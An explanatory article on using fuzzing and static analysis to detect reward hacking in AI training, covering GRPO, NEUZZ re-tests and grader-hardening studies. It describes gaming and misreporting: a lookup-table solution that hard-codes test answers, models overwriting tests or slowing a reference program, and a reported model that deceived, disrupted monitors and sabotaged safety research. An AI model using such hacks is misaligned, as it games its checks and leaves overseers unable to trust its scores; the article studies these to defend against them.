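# Can methods for finding software bugs find reward hacking in AI training?

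## What is being compared

Reward hacking happens when an AI model in training earns a high score without doing the work the score should measure. In coding and mathematics, the score now often comes from a small program that checks the model's answer, and this program, like any other, can have bugs. If the model happens to use a bug, such as a test that accepts a wrong answer, training makes the model more likely to use it again.

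Software engineers used automated tools to find bugs long before language models existed. Some of these tools run a program on millions of unusual inputs and check whether it crashes. Others scan the source code and flag lines that look dangerous, and some of these scanners are trained models. The question is whether such tools could also find the bugs that models exploit in training, or detect when a model exploits them.

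### How engineers look for bugs

Fuzzing means running a program on a large number of generated inputs and watching for misbehaviour. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) attributes fuzzing's popularity to its speed, low setup effort and success in industry. OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, has found thousands of bugs.

Suppose the program under test opens image files. The engineer starts by supplying a few ordinary images, called seeds. The fuzzer then repeats four steps, as described in *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026): pick a seed, mutate it (for example, by flipping some bytes or cutting out a chunk), run the program on the result, and save the mutated file if the program crashes. In this basic form, the fuzzer gets no information about what happens inside the program. Most of its mutations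 are wasted because a random change usually damages the file so badly that the program rejects it at once.

Coverage feedback makes the loop much more effective. Coverage is the share of a program's code, or of its branches, that a set of inputs has executed. The engineer adds lightweight instrumentation that records which code each input reaches. When a mutated file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds and mutates it further, as *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) describes. A file that gets past the first check becomes the starting point for getting past the second. Fuzzers are also more likely to select small seeds and less likely to select seeds they have already selected many times. Nicolae and colleagues describe the procedure as an evolutionary search with coverage as the measure of fitness. Some newer fuzzers train a neural network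 to choose the mutations.

Bug-finding methods need an oracle, which is whatever decides that an observed behaviour is wrong. Crashes and hangs are convenient oracles because they are rarely intended and are easy to detect automatically. But an image viewer can show every photograph upside down without crashing. To catch that bug, the engineer needs an oracle that contains the right answer, such as a second viewer whose output the first should match.

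Static analysis looks for bugs without running the program. A typical rule flags any place where text typed by a user can reach a database query unchecked. The method can examine code that no test input has ever reached, but it raises false alarms because some of the paths it flags never occur in practice. In the learned form of static analysis, researchers train a model on functions labelled "vulnerable" or "safe" instead of writing rules. The resulting vulnerability detector takes the source code of a new function and classifies it as vulnerable or safe.

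### Training against a grader

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy. In earlier applications to language models, the score came from a reward model, a second neural network that developers had trained on human preferences.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a simpler arrangement. A verification function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the same idea for programming problems, where a compiler helps check the model's code against predefined tests. DeepSeek's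 researchers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found these models susceptible to reward hacking in large training runs. Program-based scoring was therefore appealing partly because it looked harder to hack.

The literature calls the scoring program a verifier, a reward function or simply a test suite. "Grader" will do for all of them here.

How a grader's verdict turns into a change in the policy matters for everything that follows. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in graders, gives the standard recipe. The policy samples a group of *G* responses to the same prompt. The grader gives each response a reward *r* of 0 or 1. A widely used algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) then compares each response with its group:

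$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here μ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation of those rewards (a measure of how far they spread), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, *A*, is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely. The formula's only inputs are the rewards, so it doesn't account for how a response earned its reward.

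### A median function that only knows three lists

Take a task that a first-year student could do: write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The grader runs three tests, and the model can see them. The list [3, 1, 2] should give 2, the list [7] should give 7, and [5, 9, 1, 4, 8] should give 5. Here is a solution that passes all three:

```python
def median(xs):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (7,): 7, (5, 9, 1, 4, 8): 5}
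    return answers.get(tuple(xs), 0)
```

This is a lookup table. It returns the expected answer for each of the three tested lists and 0 for every other list, including [2, 1, 3], which has the same numbers as the first test in a different order.

Suppose the policy samples eight solutions, of which two are honest and correct, five fail, and one is the lookup table. Three of the eight earn a reward, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The formula gives each of the three an advantage of about 1.29, so training pushes the policy towards the lookup table as strongly as towards each correct solution. If the task were harder and every honest attempt failed, only the lookup table would earn the reward, and its advantage would rise to about 2.65. *Checking the Checkers* notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

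The lookup table is a wrong pass, meaning a solution that the grader accepts although it does not do the task. A less suspicious wrong pass is a function that sorts the list and returns the middle element, which works on all three test lists because each has an odd number of elements. It fails on [1, 2, 3, 4], where the median is 2.5, the average of the two middle numbers. Most programmers would call this function an ordinary mistake and the lookup table a cheat, yet both earn full reward. NIST, the US standards agency, discusses this distinction for tests of finished models. It says that a valid measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, and it sets the model's understanding aside.

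Real cases look much like the toy one. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to attack the tests of SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark of programming tasks. One of the successful attacks was a query rewriter that consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Rajan found another example, which nobody had requested, in a public set of solutions that developers had used to train a coding agent. This solution recognised the test's random seeds and returned answers from a built-in table. It was in the training set because it had passed its tests.

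The behaviour is also older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

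Definitions of reward hacking come in two kinds. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, defines it as an agent obtaining reward without accomplishing the intended task. A single lookup table can meet this definition. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines it over the course of training, as a policy raising its trained reward while the true objective falls. A training run can contain many hacks under the first definition without meeting the second, for instance if the policy gets better at the real task while also learning a few hacks. The sections below use the first definition because it can be applied to one solution at a time.

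Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the objective is a reward or a score. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the wider term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In its example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the block upside down instead.

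When a policy learns to hack its grader, its score no longer measures its skill, and the developer may not find out until someone relies on the model. Learning to hack can also make a model more broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found this in 2025 in a model that learned to hack real production coding environments. According to Rogero's summary in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the model deceived, disrupted monitors and sabotaged safety research far more often. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

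### Three things to test

In the median example, a tester could examine the grader, the submitted solution or the policy that wrote it. Fixing a problem in one can leave problems in the others. Deleting the lookup table from the solution does not repair the grader's three tests, and adding a fourth test will not by itself remove a habit the policy has already learned.

**The grader.** Here the program under test is the grader, and its inputs are whole solutions. It misbehaves when it accepts a wrong one. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, writes this down exactly. For a completion *c*, meaning whatever text the model submits, let *A(c)* be 1 if the grader accepts it and *T(c)* be 1 if it is truly correct. The dangerous event is then

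$$A(c) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad T(c) = 0,$$

which Ray calls a silent false positive. It is silent because nothing crashes: the grader runs to the end and returns a perfectly ordinary reward. The tests themselves are only part of what can go wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a coding environment, built on purpose to be hackable, in which the model can overwrite the tests that evaluate it. *Multi-step SWE* guards against this sort of thing by running the agent's code under a user account that can neither write to the reward file nor read the expected outputs.

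**The submitted solution.** A solution to a coding task is an ordinary program, so checking it is the closest match to what fuzzers and static analysers already do. For the median function, the inputs are lists and misbehaviour is a wrong number. A tester can generate a thousand random lists and compare the results with those of a reference solution accepted as correct. The lookup table would fail almost immediately. A tester can also read the code, where a dictionary containing the exact test inputs would be hard to explain innocently. Either way, the tester learns only about this one solution.

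When testers examine the **policy**, the inputs are tasks, and the misbehaviour is a tendency, such as writing lookup tables when the tests are visible. Because the policy's outputs are sampled, the same prompt may produce an honest function on one run and a lookup table on another, so a tester has to estimate how often each occurs. The policy is a very large collection of numerical weights, with no source code in which to find a faulty line, so testers rely on hack detectors. A detector can be a language-model judge that reviews the policy's work, a classifier, or a probe, which is a small model trained to predict from the policy's internal activations whether it is hacking.

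### The policy as fuzzer

Reinforcement learning works much like a fuzzing campaign against the developer's own grader, though the developer usually doesn't want one. In ordinary fuzzing, engineers use a tool to feed a program inputs that might break it. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the inputs and the grader is the program that processes them. Reward replaces coverage as the feedback that guides the search. A fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new code and builds on them, while training makes the outputs that earned reward more likely and then samples again.

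The policy can find bugs in the grader without seeing its source code. Ray points out that repeated reward feedback is enough, and that ordinary training supplies it. A fuzzer that hits a bug gives the engineer a file that reproduces it, but a policy leaves no equivalent. When it hits a bug, the average reward goes up, which looks just like progress on a training chart.

Lehman and colleagues call cases like this "unintended debugging". In 1997, the software engineering researcher Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions turned up suspiciously early. The evolved controllers were applying a force so large that the number overflowed in the simulator's memory and sometimes came out as zero, which the simulator treated as no stress on the plane or the pilot. The controllers would have been catastrophic on a real aircraft, but they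 exposed a bug in the simulator. The experience led to ideas about using evolution deliberately to test software, and people in the field later recognised that work as an early contribution to what became search-based software engineering. Fuzzing with coverage feedback is also an evolutionary search, so a tool that finds bugs and an optimiser that games its score can use the same kind of search.

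A LessWrong post, *rlvr that rewards red teaming the training environment*, proposes making the policy's role official. After each task, the model would see its score and choose either to submit its answer as usual or to file a report explaining why the grader scored it too generously. A valid report would earn more than the exploit itself. The author had not tried this. One commenter identified the main difficulty as finding an efficient and robust way to verify the bug reports, which also have to be graded.

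### The argument for transfer

The case for borrowing from software testing rests on four premises.

1. Graders are programs, and they have bugs.
2. Bug-finding methods find bugs of the kind that graders have.
3. Telling hacked work from honest work resembles telling vulnerable code from safe code.
4. The target stays the same while it is tested.

If all four hold, developers can reuse the existing tools mostly unchanged and draw on decades of experience of where those tools fail.

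Premise 1 is about the grader alone. In Ray's examples of grader bugs, a mathematics grader accepts the first number it finds anywhere in the response, or a code grader treats printed text as proof that the program works. Programmers make small mistakes like these every day.

Premise 2 applies to both the grader and submitted solutions, since a tester can run either as a program. It requires the method to generate an input that triggers the bug and an oracle to detect that something went wrong. For a solution to the median task, a reference solution can serve as the oracle. For a grader, the oracle must determine Ray's *T(c)*, which is whether an arbitrary piece of submitted work is correct. A grader that already computed *T(c)* reliably would have no wrong passes to find.

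Premise 3 concerns the solution and the policy. Vulnerability detectors and hack detectors look similar. Both take in a piece of work and return a verdict, and both have to find a flaw that may occupy two lines of otherwise normal material. The premise matters because researchers know a lot about how vulnerability detectors fail and, if the resemblance is real, could check hack detectors for the same failures. In the median example, the function that sorts the list and returns the middle element is hard to label because it passes despite being wrong but shows no sign of cheating. A detector's accuracy will depend on which label the function gets.

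Engineers rarely state premise 4 because it is obvious in ordinary testing. An image viewer has the same bugs after a weekend of fuzzing as it had before. A grader file also stays the same until somebody edits it, and so does a solution once the policy has submitted it. The premise matters mainly for the policy, which training keeps changing, sometimes in response to the detector that is testing it.

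The premises can also fail one at a time. If the third is false, hack detectors would need their own evidence, but fuzzing a grader before training would make just as much sense. If the second is false, a developer could know that a grader has bugs and still have no better way to find them than to start training and see which ones the policy finds.

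## Learned fuzzers: how they search and how they fared when re-tested

A bug-finding method is only useful on graders if it can produce an input that triggers the bug. Fuzzers with coverage feedback do this by trial and error. They tend to stall once they have reached the easy code, because a random change to a ten-kilobyte file rarely hits the one or two bytes that decide the next branch. Several research groups have therefore trained neural networks to choose which bytes to change. The best-known paper, NEUZZ, reported in 2018 that its fuzzer covered three times as much new code as its rivals. Later re-tests found a much smaller advantage or none. The reasons for this gap also apply to any attempt to train a model to search for reward hacks.

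### How NEUZZ chooses which bytes to change

Fuzzing is a search for inputs that trigger bugs. She, Pei and colleagues (2018) point out in *NEUZZ* that the search can't efficiently maximise a function that equals 1 for inputs that trigger a bug and 0 for all others, because that function is flat almost everywhere and so doesn't show which changes to an input would help. Coverage is more informative, but it also changes in jumps, because a program either takes a branch or doesn't. They therefore trained a neural network to imitate the program's branching smoothly. The fuzzer uses the network as a surrogate, following its slope because the program has none. They call this neural program smoothing.

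The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the inputs. A conventional fuzzer called AFL runs for an hour and leaves about 2,000 input files.
2. Record the coverage of each file as a bitmap, a row of zeros and ones with one entry per edge. An edge is a jump from one block of the program's code to another, and its entry is 1 if the file made the program take that jump.
3. Train a network to predict the bitmap from the bytes of the file. NEUZZ's network is small, with a single hidden layer. It trains in under two minutes and reaches about 95% accuracy on files held back for testing.
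4. Pick a seed file and an edge, and compute how strongly each byte affects the prediction for that edge.
5. Mutate the bytes with the largest effect and run the real program on the results. After a million mutations, add the files that reached new edges to the training data and retrain.

Step 4 is ordinary calculus. Write $f_i(x)$ for the network's prediction, between 0 and 1, that file $x$ will trigger edge $i$. The gradient for byte $j$ is

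$$G_j = \frac{\partial f_i(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

In step 5, the fuzzer takes the bytes for which $G_j$ is largest in absolute value and moves each one in the direction of its gradient:

$$x_j' = x_j + m \cdot \text{sign}(G_j), \qquad m = 1, 2, \dots, 255.$$

It cuts off any value outside the legal range of 0 to 255, then does the same in the opposite direction. It starts with a few bytes and increases their number exponentially.

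Suppose an image viewer contains this fragment, where `x` is the file:

```c
if (x[40] > 200) {
    wide();
    if (x[900] == 77) crash();
}
```

Some of the training files reached `wide()` and many didn't, so the network can learn what separates them. For illustration, say it has learned

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_{40} - 200)/10}}.$$

If byte 40 of a seed is 180, the prediction is 0.12. The gradient is $f(1-f)/10$, or about 0.01, for byte 40 and zero for all the others, so the fuzzer picks byte 40 and increases it one step at a time. The twenty-first mutation sets it to 201, and the program calls `wide()`. The program's behavior alone would not have shown which byte to change or in which direction, because changing byte 40 from 180 to 181 does not change which branch the program takes.

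The call to `crash()` is harder to reach. NEUZZ only models edges that at least one training file has triggered, and no training file has reached `crash()`, so the network has no output for it. *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing*, by Wu, Jiang and colleagues, describes how NEUZZ normally finds new code indirectly. It takes the gradient for an edge it already knows and changes the bytes that control that edge, to try to make the program take the neighbouring edge instead. Here the known neighbour is the edge that skips `crash()`. But every training file that entered `wide()` also skipped `crash()`, and NEUZZ merges edges that always occur together into one label. The gradient of the merged label points to byte 40, and nothing in the data shows that byte 900 matters.

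She and her colleagues knew that exact comparisons like this one are difficult. For a benchmark in which four-byte "magic numbers" guard the bugs, they added instrumentation that exposes each byte comparison. The network's gradient located the first critical byte, and the fuzzer then tried all 256 values for each of the neighbouring bytes. This worked well, though it relied heavily on program analysis and brute force.

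NEUZZ's main results came from 24-hour runs on ten real programs. On `readelf`, a tool that displays the contents of executable files, NEUZZ reached 4,942 new edges, compared with 746 for AFL. Across the programs, NEUZZ found 60 bugs and AFL found 29.

### Other ways to put a model in the loop

*MTFuzz* (She, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) trained one network on three kinds of coverage. The network predicts which edges a file triggers, how close the file came to the edges it missed, and which function calls led to the edges it reached. A missed edge scores 0.5 if the program took the edge leading up to it and 0 if it didn't get that far, so the fuzzer can favor files that came closer to a missed edge. MTFuzz ranks bytes by their effect on the network's compressed internal description of the file, which all three predictions share. The paper reported twice NEUZZ's edge coverage on average and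 71 bugs against 60.

An earlier design used a recurrent network, a type built for sequences, to filter AFL's mutations. The network learned which bytes had mattered in past mutations and blocked changes to other bytes, which removed about half of all mutations. The NEUZZ paper found that this could double AFL's coverage for a given number of mutations on some programs, but that the recurrent network took about twenty times as long to train as NEUZZ's own network.

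The background review by Nicolae and colleagues also covers fuzzers trained by reinforcement learning and generative fuzzers. In the first kind, the action is choosing a mutation and the reward is typically new coverage, so the model learns to choose mutations that have been rewarded before. A generative fuzzer learns the structure of valid files from a collection of examples and then writes new files from scratch, which helps with strict file formats.

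### The re-tests

Wu and colleagues ran the first large re-test in 2022. They kept nine of the original ten programs and added 19 that other fuzzing papers had often used. On average, NEUZZ still covered more edges than AFL, but only 10.5% more, while the original paper had implied about 2.7 times as many. Results varied widely by program, from 31.2% fewer edges than AFL to 180.5% more. NEUZZ beat AFL on only ten of the 19 added programs. It did better on larger programs, and the original ten had included several of those. Part of the gap between the two papers' results came from how edges were counted. By the original paper's measure, NEUZZ's advantage in the re-test was 35.3%.

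They then tested whether the gradients helped by building a reversed NEUZZ that concentrated on the bytes with the smallest gradients. If the gradients were as valuable as the original results suggested, this version should have found far fewer edges. The normal version found only 8.1% more, and the reversed one found more on five of the 28 programs. So the gradients carry some information, but most of NEUZZ's coverage didn't depend on them. Replacing the simple network with more elaborate ones changed average edge coverage by 1% to 3%.

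One measurement from the re-test makes the original comparison look worse. AFL alternates between a slow stage that works through a fixed list of mutations and a "havoc" stage that makes random ones. During havoc, AFL found 2.26 new edges per second, compared with 0.26 for NEUZZ. AFL's rate over the whole run was only 0.24, which suggests that it spent most of its time in the slow stage. The havoc stage builds on what the slow stage finds, so AFL's two rates aren't independent. Even so, NEUZZ was compared with a fuzzer that apparently ran its random search only a small part of the time.

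Wu and colleagues used these findings to build PreFuzz. It skips edges whose neighbours the fuzzer has already explored, and it adds to NEUZZ a random stage that uses code from AFL. PreFuzz reached 43.1% more edges than NEUZZ. The random stage alone accounts for about two thirds of that gain.

An even larger re-evaluation, by Nicolae and colleagues in 2023, used more than 11 years of processor time and 5.5 years of GPU time on 23 programs. It compared the neural fuzzers with AFL, its actively developed successor AFL++, and other conventional fuzzers. The original performance claims did not hold. To check whether poor engineering explained the poor results, the team rebuilt NEUZZ as a component of AFL++ and fixed its practical problems. Performance improved considerably, but conventional fuzzers still almost always did better, even though only the neural fuzzers had a GPU in addition to the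 usual processor.

NEUZZ's creators, She, Pei and colleagues (2024), reject this verdict in *When Revisiting is Wrong!*. They say that the re-evaluation contained several serious bugs, including a faulty initialisation, a program crash and errors in collecting the training data and the results, and that the training data were noisy. In their own corrected runs, NEUZZ outperformed AFL on four programs, with five runs each.

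If the rebuttal is right, some of the 2023 numbers understate NEUZZ. But it doesn't compare NEUZZ with AFL++, so it leaves open the more important question of whether neural fuzzers beat the best conventional ones. A win over AFL on four programs also doesn't restore a threefold lead, and it is consistent with the earlier finding of a modest average advantage that varies widely between programs.

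### Why the surrogate helped so little

Nicolae and colleagues found that earlier papers had used slow or outdated baselines, which is part of the explanation. Speed matters in fuzzing because a tool that runs twice as many inputs per second gets twice as many chances to find a bug. A learned fuzzer spends time training a network and computing gradients, while a conventional fuzzer spends that time running the program.

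The other causes lie in the method. The surrogate is a smooth curve imitating a program that changes suddenly at its branches, so it is least accurate at the branches, where the fuzzer needs accuracy. In the image viewer example, the correct value is 0 when byte 40 is 100 and also when it is 200, the last value before the program changes its behaviour. The network predicts 0.00005 at 100 but 0.5 at 200.

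An overall accuracy of 95% doesn't rule this out. Suppose only 20 of 2,000 training files trigger a certain edge. A network that always predicts "no" for that edge is right 99% of the time and has learned nothing about it. MTFuzz reports that standard training often misses rare edges for this reason, and it gives mistakes on them more weight. The weight is the number of files that miss the edge divided by the number that trigger it, here 1,980/20, or 99. If no file triggers the edge, the formula divides by zero, and the network has no example of the edge to learn from.

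A fuzzer is meant to find new behaviour, but its surrogate learns only from behaviour already seen. NEUZZ, by its own description, drops edges that its training data never reached. Engineering can't remove this limit, and the dispute over the 2023 experiments doesn't affect it. The surrogate can still help when new code lies next to a branch it has learned to predict, as `wide()` did. It helps little when reaching new code depends on a byte that has never affected the program's behaviour before.

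### Coverage as a stand-in for bugs

Engineers run fuzzers to find bugs, but most of these results count edges. Bugs are so rare that two fuzzers may find three and four in a day, a difference that could easily be luck, whereas edges number in the thousands. Edge counts are also relevant to finding bugs, because a test can't expose a bug in a line that it never runs. But running the line doesn't guarantee that the bug will show. For example, a line that divides by a number taken from the file fails only when that number is zero.

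Studies disagree about how strongly code coverage is linked to the number of bugs found. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for comparing fuzzers, found mostly rank correlations below 0.60 between line coverage and unique bugs. On `tcpdump`, a tool that displays network traffic, one fuzzer had the highest coverage and another found the most bugs.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers for 23 hours on 24 programs and compared the coverage they reached with the bugs they found. The study found a very strong correlation between coverage and bugs found, but no strong agreement between the fuzzers' rankings on the two measures. The fuzzer with the most coverage may therefore not be the one that finds the most bugs.

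An invented example shows how this can happen. Three fuzzers cover 5,000, 9,000 and 9,100 edges and find 2, 12 and 10 bugs. The correlation between coverage and bugs found is 0.98, because the first fuzzer is far behind the others on both. Yet a developer who chose by coverage would pick the third fuzzer, even though the second found more bugs. Coverage is good for telling a poor fuzzer from a decent one but unreliable for choosing between two good ones.

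Rankings also depend on test conditions. Böhme and colleagues found that results after one hour did not strongly agree with results after 23 hours. *Fuzzing* (2022) found that the choice of test programs significantly affects which fuzzer achieves the most coverage. In one of the paper's comparisons, LibFuzzer usually lost to all three other fuzzers, but in another it beat AFL every time. AFL++ usually beat AFL in both comparisons, which is another reason to include AFL++ in any test of NEUZZ.

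Counting crashes instead of edges can overstate how many bugs a fuzzer finds, because thousands of files can trigger the same bug. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) examined 57,142 crashing inputs that a common method had classified as unique, and nine patches fixed all of them. A fuzzer called AFLFast was far ahead of AFL by the inflated count, but it was only slightly more likely than AFL to find more actual bugs in a given run.

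Graders have a similar problem. Coverage and crash counts stand in for something harder to measure, and a tool can raise its score without getting much better at what the score is meant to measure. Coverage may be an even weaker guide for fuzzing a grader. In the median task, a single honest solution makes the grader run all three of its tests, so coverage is complete even though the lookup table still passes.

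### Language models as fuzzers

NEUZZ's network learns from scratch which bytes changed which branches in one program, but not that the file is an image or that images have a width. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) similarly says that the network captures the behaviour of a program and not its meaning. A language model has been trained on documentation, source code and bug reports before the fuzzing starts, so it can use what it learned from them to write an input that nobody has tried on this program.

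Compilers are a natural target for learned fuzzers because flipping random bytes in a C program nearly always produces a file that the compiler rejects immediately. A language model can write valid but odd programs, and the fuzzer can keep those that reach new parts of the compiler and prompt the model for variations.

*FunFuzz* (2026) describes a fuzzer of this kind and tests it on current versions of GCC and Clang, two widely used compilers. The evaluation used three independent 24-hour runs and merged crashes with the same cause. FunFuzz found 14 distinct bugs in GCC's C compiler, while Fuzz4All, an earlier language-model fuzzer, found 5. In the C++ compiler, FunFuzz found 24 and Fuzz4All found 15.

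The third competitor on C was Kitten, a good conventional fuzzer that uses no language model and instead rearranges existing programs according to the language's grammar. It found 9 bugs, fewer than FunFuzz, the newest language-model fuzzer, but more than Fuzz4All, the older one. Comparing FunFuzz only with Fuzz4All would not have shown how a conventional fuzzer ranked, a gap similar to that in the early NEUZZ comparisons, which left out AFL++.

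These results are better evidence for language models than the 2018 results were for neural smoothing, because they count bugs and include a strong conventional fuzzer for comparison. But the numbers are small, and equal hours do not guarantee equal computation. FunFuzz also counts only failures inside the compiler, so it would miss a compiler that turned a correct program into a wrong one without failing. The same kind of count would miss a grader's silent false positives.

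### Searching for hacks that nobody has seen

A developer could copy NEUZZ's approach directly by collecting the solutions a policy has submitted, training a network to predict which ones the grader accepts, and using that network to search for solutions that pass without doing the task.

Before the first hack, the records contain no incorrect solution that passed, so "the grader accepts it" and "it does the task" are the same label, just as "enters `wide()`" and "skips `crash()`" were in the image viewer. The network can become very good at predicting acceptance without learning how it differs from correctness. A search guided by it would look for more solutions like those that have already passed. Giving rare cases more weight wouldn't help, because the records contain no hacks yet.

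The policy doesn't have this disadvantage, because the real grader scores every sample and the policy doesn't need to predict what the grader will do. In this respect it is closer to AFL than to NEUZZ.

A surrogate becomes more useful once the records include a few hacks. It might find variations on a known lookup table quite efficiently, as NEUZZ finds code next to a branch it has learned. It would still be weakest at finding hacks that work differently, such as overwriting the test file, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before training.

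A language model used as an attacker can get around part of this problem. Its training data includes examples of programmers hard-coding expected answers and of tests that sometimes rely on files they shouldn't, so it doesn't need an example from the grader at hand. It may not find more than a simpler method, however. A fair test would compare it with a large number of ordinary samples from the policy, checked with the same care and using the same amount of compute. NEUZZ's apparent threefold advantage over its rivals did not hold up in a comparison of this sort.

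## Testing the grader as a program

The simplest way to fuzz a grader is to write wrong answers, run the grader on them and count how many it accepts. This needs no trained model. Ray built a small system of this kind for use before training begins, and it is the most direct application of fuzzing to graders. Other studies use language models to find and repair a grader's bugs, which extends the method to much larger tasks.

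### Fuzzing with wrong answers

Ray tested graders for arithmetic problems, short Python functions and tool calls. Tool calls are structured requests a model sends to another program, such as a calendar. For each kind of task, Ray wrote a buggy grader with a few realistic mistakes and a strict grader without them. The test has five stages.

1. Write seed tasks, each with a prompt and a correct answer.
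2. Mutate the answers in chosen ways, for example by adding a contradictory second answer or changing one value in a tool call. Each mutated answer carries a label that states whether it is correct.
3. Run the buggy grader and the strict grader on the same answer.
4. Save a record of each decision.
5. Calculate the error rates from the saved records.

Suppose the task is to multiply 12 by 12, and a mutated answer reads "It looks like 144, but the final answer is 150." A grader that checks only the first number will accept this answer. The strict grader checks the number after the words "final answer" and rejects it. The tester uses the strict grader as the oracle, or reference, and inspects the cases where the two disagree. Engineers call this differential testing. Some mutations, such as writing 144 as 288/2, leave the answer correct, so the test can also catch a grader that rejects correct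 answers.

Over ten runs with different random seeds, the buggy graders accepted 83% of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87% in tool calls and 56% in code, while the strict graders accepted none.

Ray then added a feedback loop like the one in a coverage-guided fuzzer, which keeps and mutates inputs that reach new code. Ray's loop instead kept and mutated answers that the buggy grader had accepted and the strict one had rejected. Such disagreements made up 51% of all cases in mathematics, 89% in tool calls and 53% in code before this adaptive round, and 100% in all three after it. Because the round built on answers that had already passed, the 100% figures mean that rewording a successful exploit didn't stop it from working, not that the buggy graders accept everything.

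The saved records also help a developer decide what to fix. Ray added the strict grader's checks to the buggy grader step by step. In mathematics, requiring a marked final answer cut the wrong passes from 100 of 120 to 28. A check for contradictory answers removed none of those 28, but a stricter comparison of numbers removed them all. In code, wrong passes fell from 55 of 100 to 26 when the grader stopped accepting printed text as proof, and hidden tests removed the rest.

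A search that uses only the reward can find these bugs quickly. When Ray drew answers from a fixed pool, every trial on mathematics and tool calls produced an exploit within four tries. A very simple reinforcement learning algorithm, rewarded by the buggy mathematics grader, reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict grader accepted only 17% of its answers. When the strict grader supplied the reward, the average reward was 0.91 and the strict grader accepted 91% of the answers.

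None of these rates estimates how buggy real graders are. The tasks are toy problems, Ray planted the bugs, and the mutations target those bugs. The strict grader is only a proxy for the truth, so its score of zero applies only to the cases in the test. The answers also come from fixed templates, while a language model in training can produce many answers that no template covers.

Ray ran a smaller test on open-source checkers with no planted bugs. One of them, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers to mathematics problems. All ten were partial answers, which contain the right number but never present it as the final answer. Some developers would accept these, so the result is closer to a disagreement about what counts as an answer than to a clear bug. A checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones, but it could parse only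 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify.

A third checker, jsonschema, rejected all 80 bad tool calls in the test, but it couldn't parse any of them, so its actual checks never ran. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many cases a grader could parse as well as how many it wrongly passed.

### Models that attack and models that repair

Templates are much less useful for terminal tasks, where a model works at a Linux command line and tests then check the state of the machine. The submission is everything the model did to the machine, so a tester can't list the ways it might be wrong.

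*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to attack 1,968 terminal tasks from five benchmarks. The models were told to pass the tests without doing the task. They received the task description but not the grader's source code. A language-model judge classed 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks. The models hacked 323 of the tasks, or 16%.

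The exact share of hackable tasks is uncertain. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 331, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts 409 out of 1,860, or 22%. All three papers report 3,632 hacks by the same three models, so they probably found the same hacks but counted the tasks differently. The counts differ a lot for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark of 89 tasks, where one paper counts 13 hackable tasks and another counts 47.

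Many tasks had several flaws. One task asked the model to set up a virtual display for a test server. Attackers found three ways to pass without doing so: faking the required software, faking the running process, and replacing the tool that reports the display's settings. A repair that blocks only one of these leaves the other two open.

For this reason, Zhong and colleagues alternate between attacking the grader and repairing it. In each round, an attacker gets up to three attempts to pass the tests without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second model changes the grader to reject that exploit. A third model, the solver, then attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the solver passes, and the next attacker faces the repaired grader. The loop ends when an attacker fails all three attempts or after ten rounds.

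The attacker inside the loop can read the grader's source code, which a policy in training normally can't. This advantage is meant to let a weak model find bugs that a stronger one might find without help. KernelBench, for example, is a benchmark that rewards fast code for graphics processors, scoring submitted code by its speed relative to a reference program. On one task, attackers with the source code twice found that they could slow down the reference program instead of speeding up their own code. No attacker found this in 49 attempts without the source code.

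Gemini 3 Flash did all the attacking and repairing in the loop. The researchers then tested the repaired graders against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks succeeded 76% of the time against the original grader and never against the repaired one. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, its attack success rate fell from 39% to 17%.

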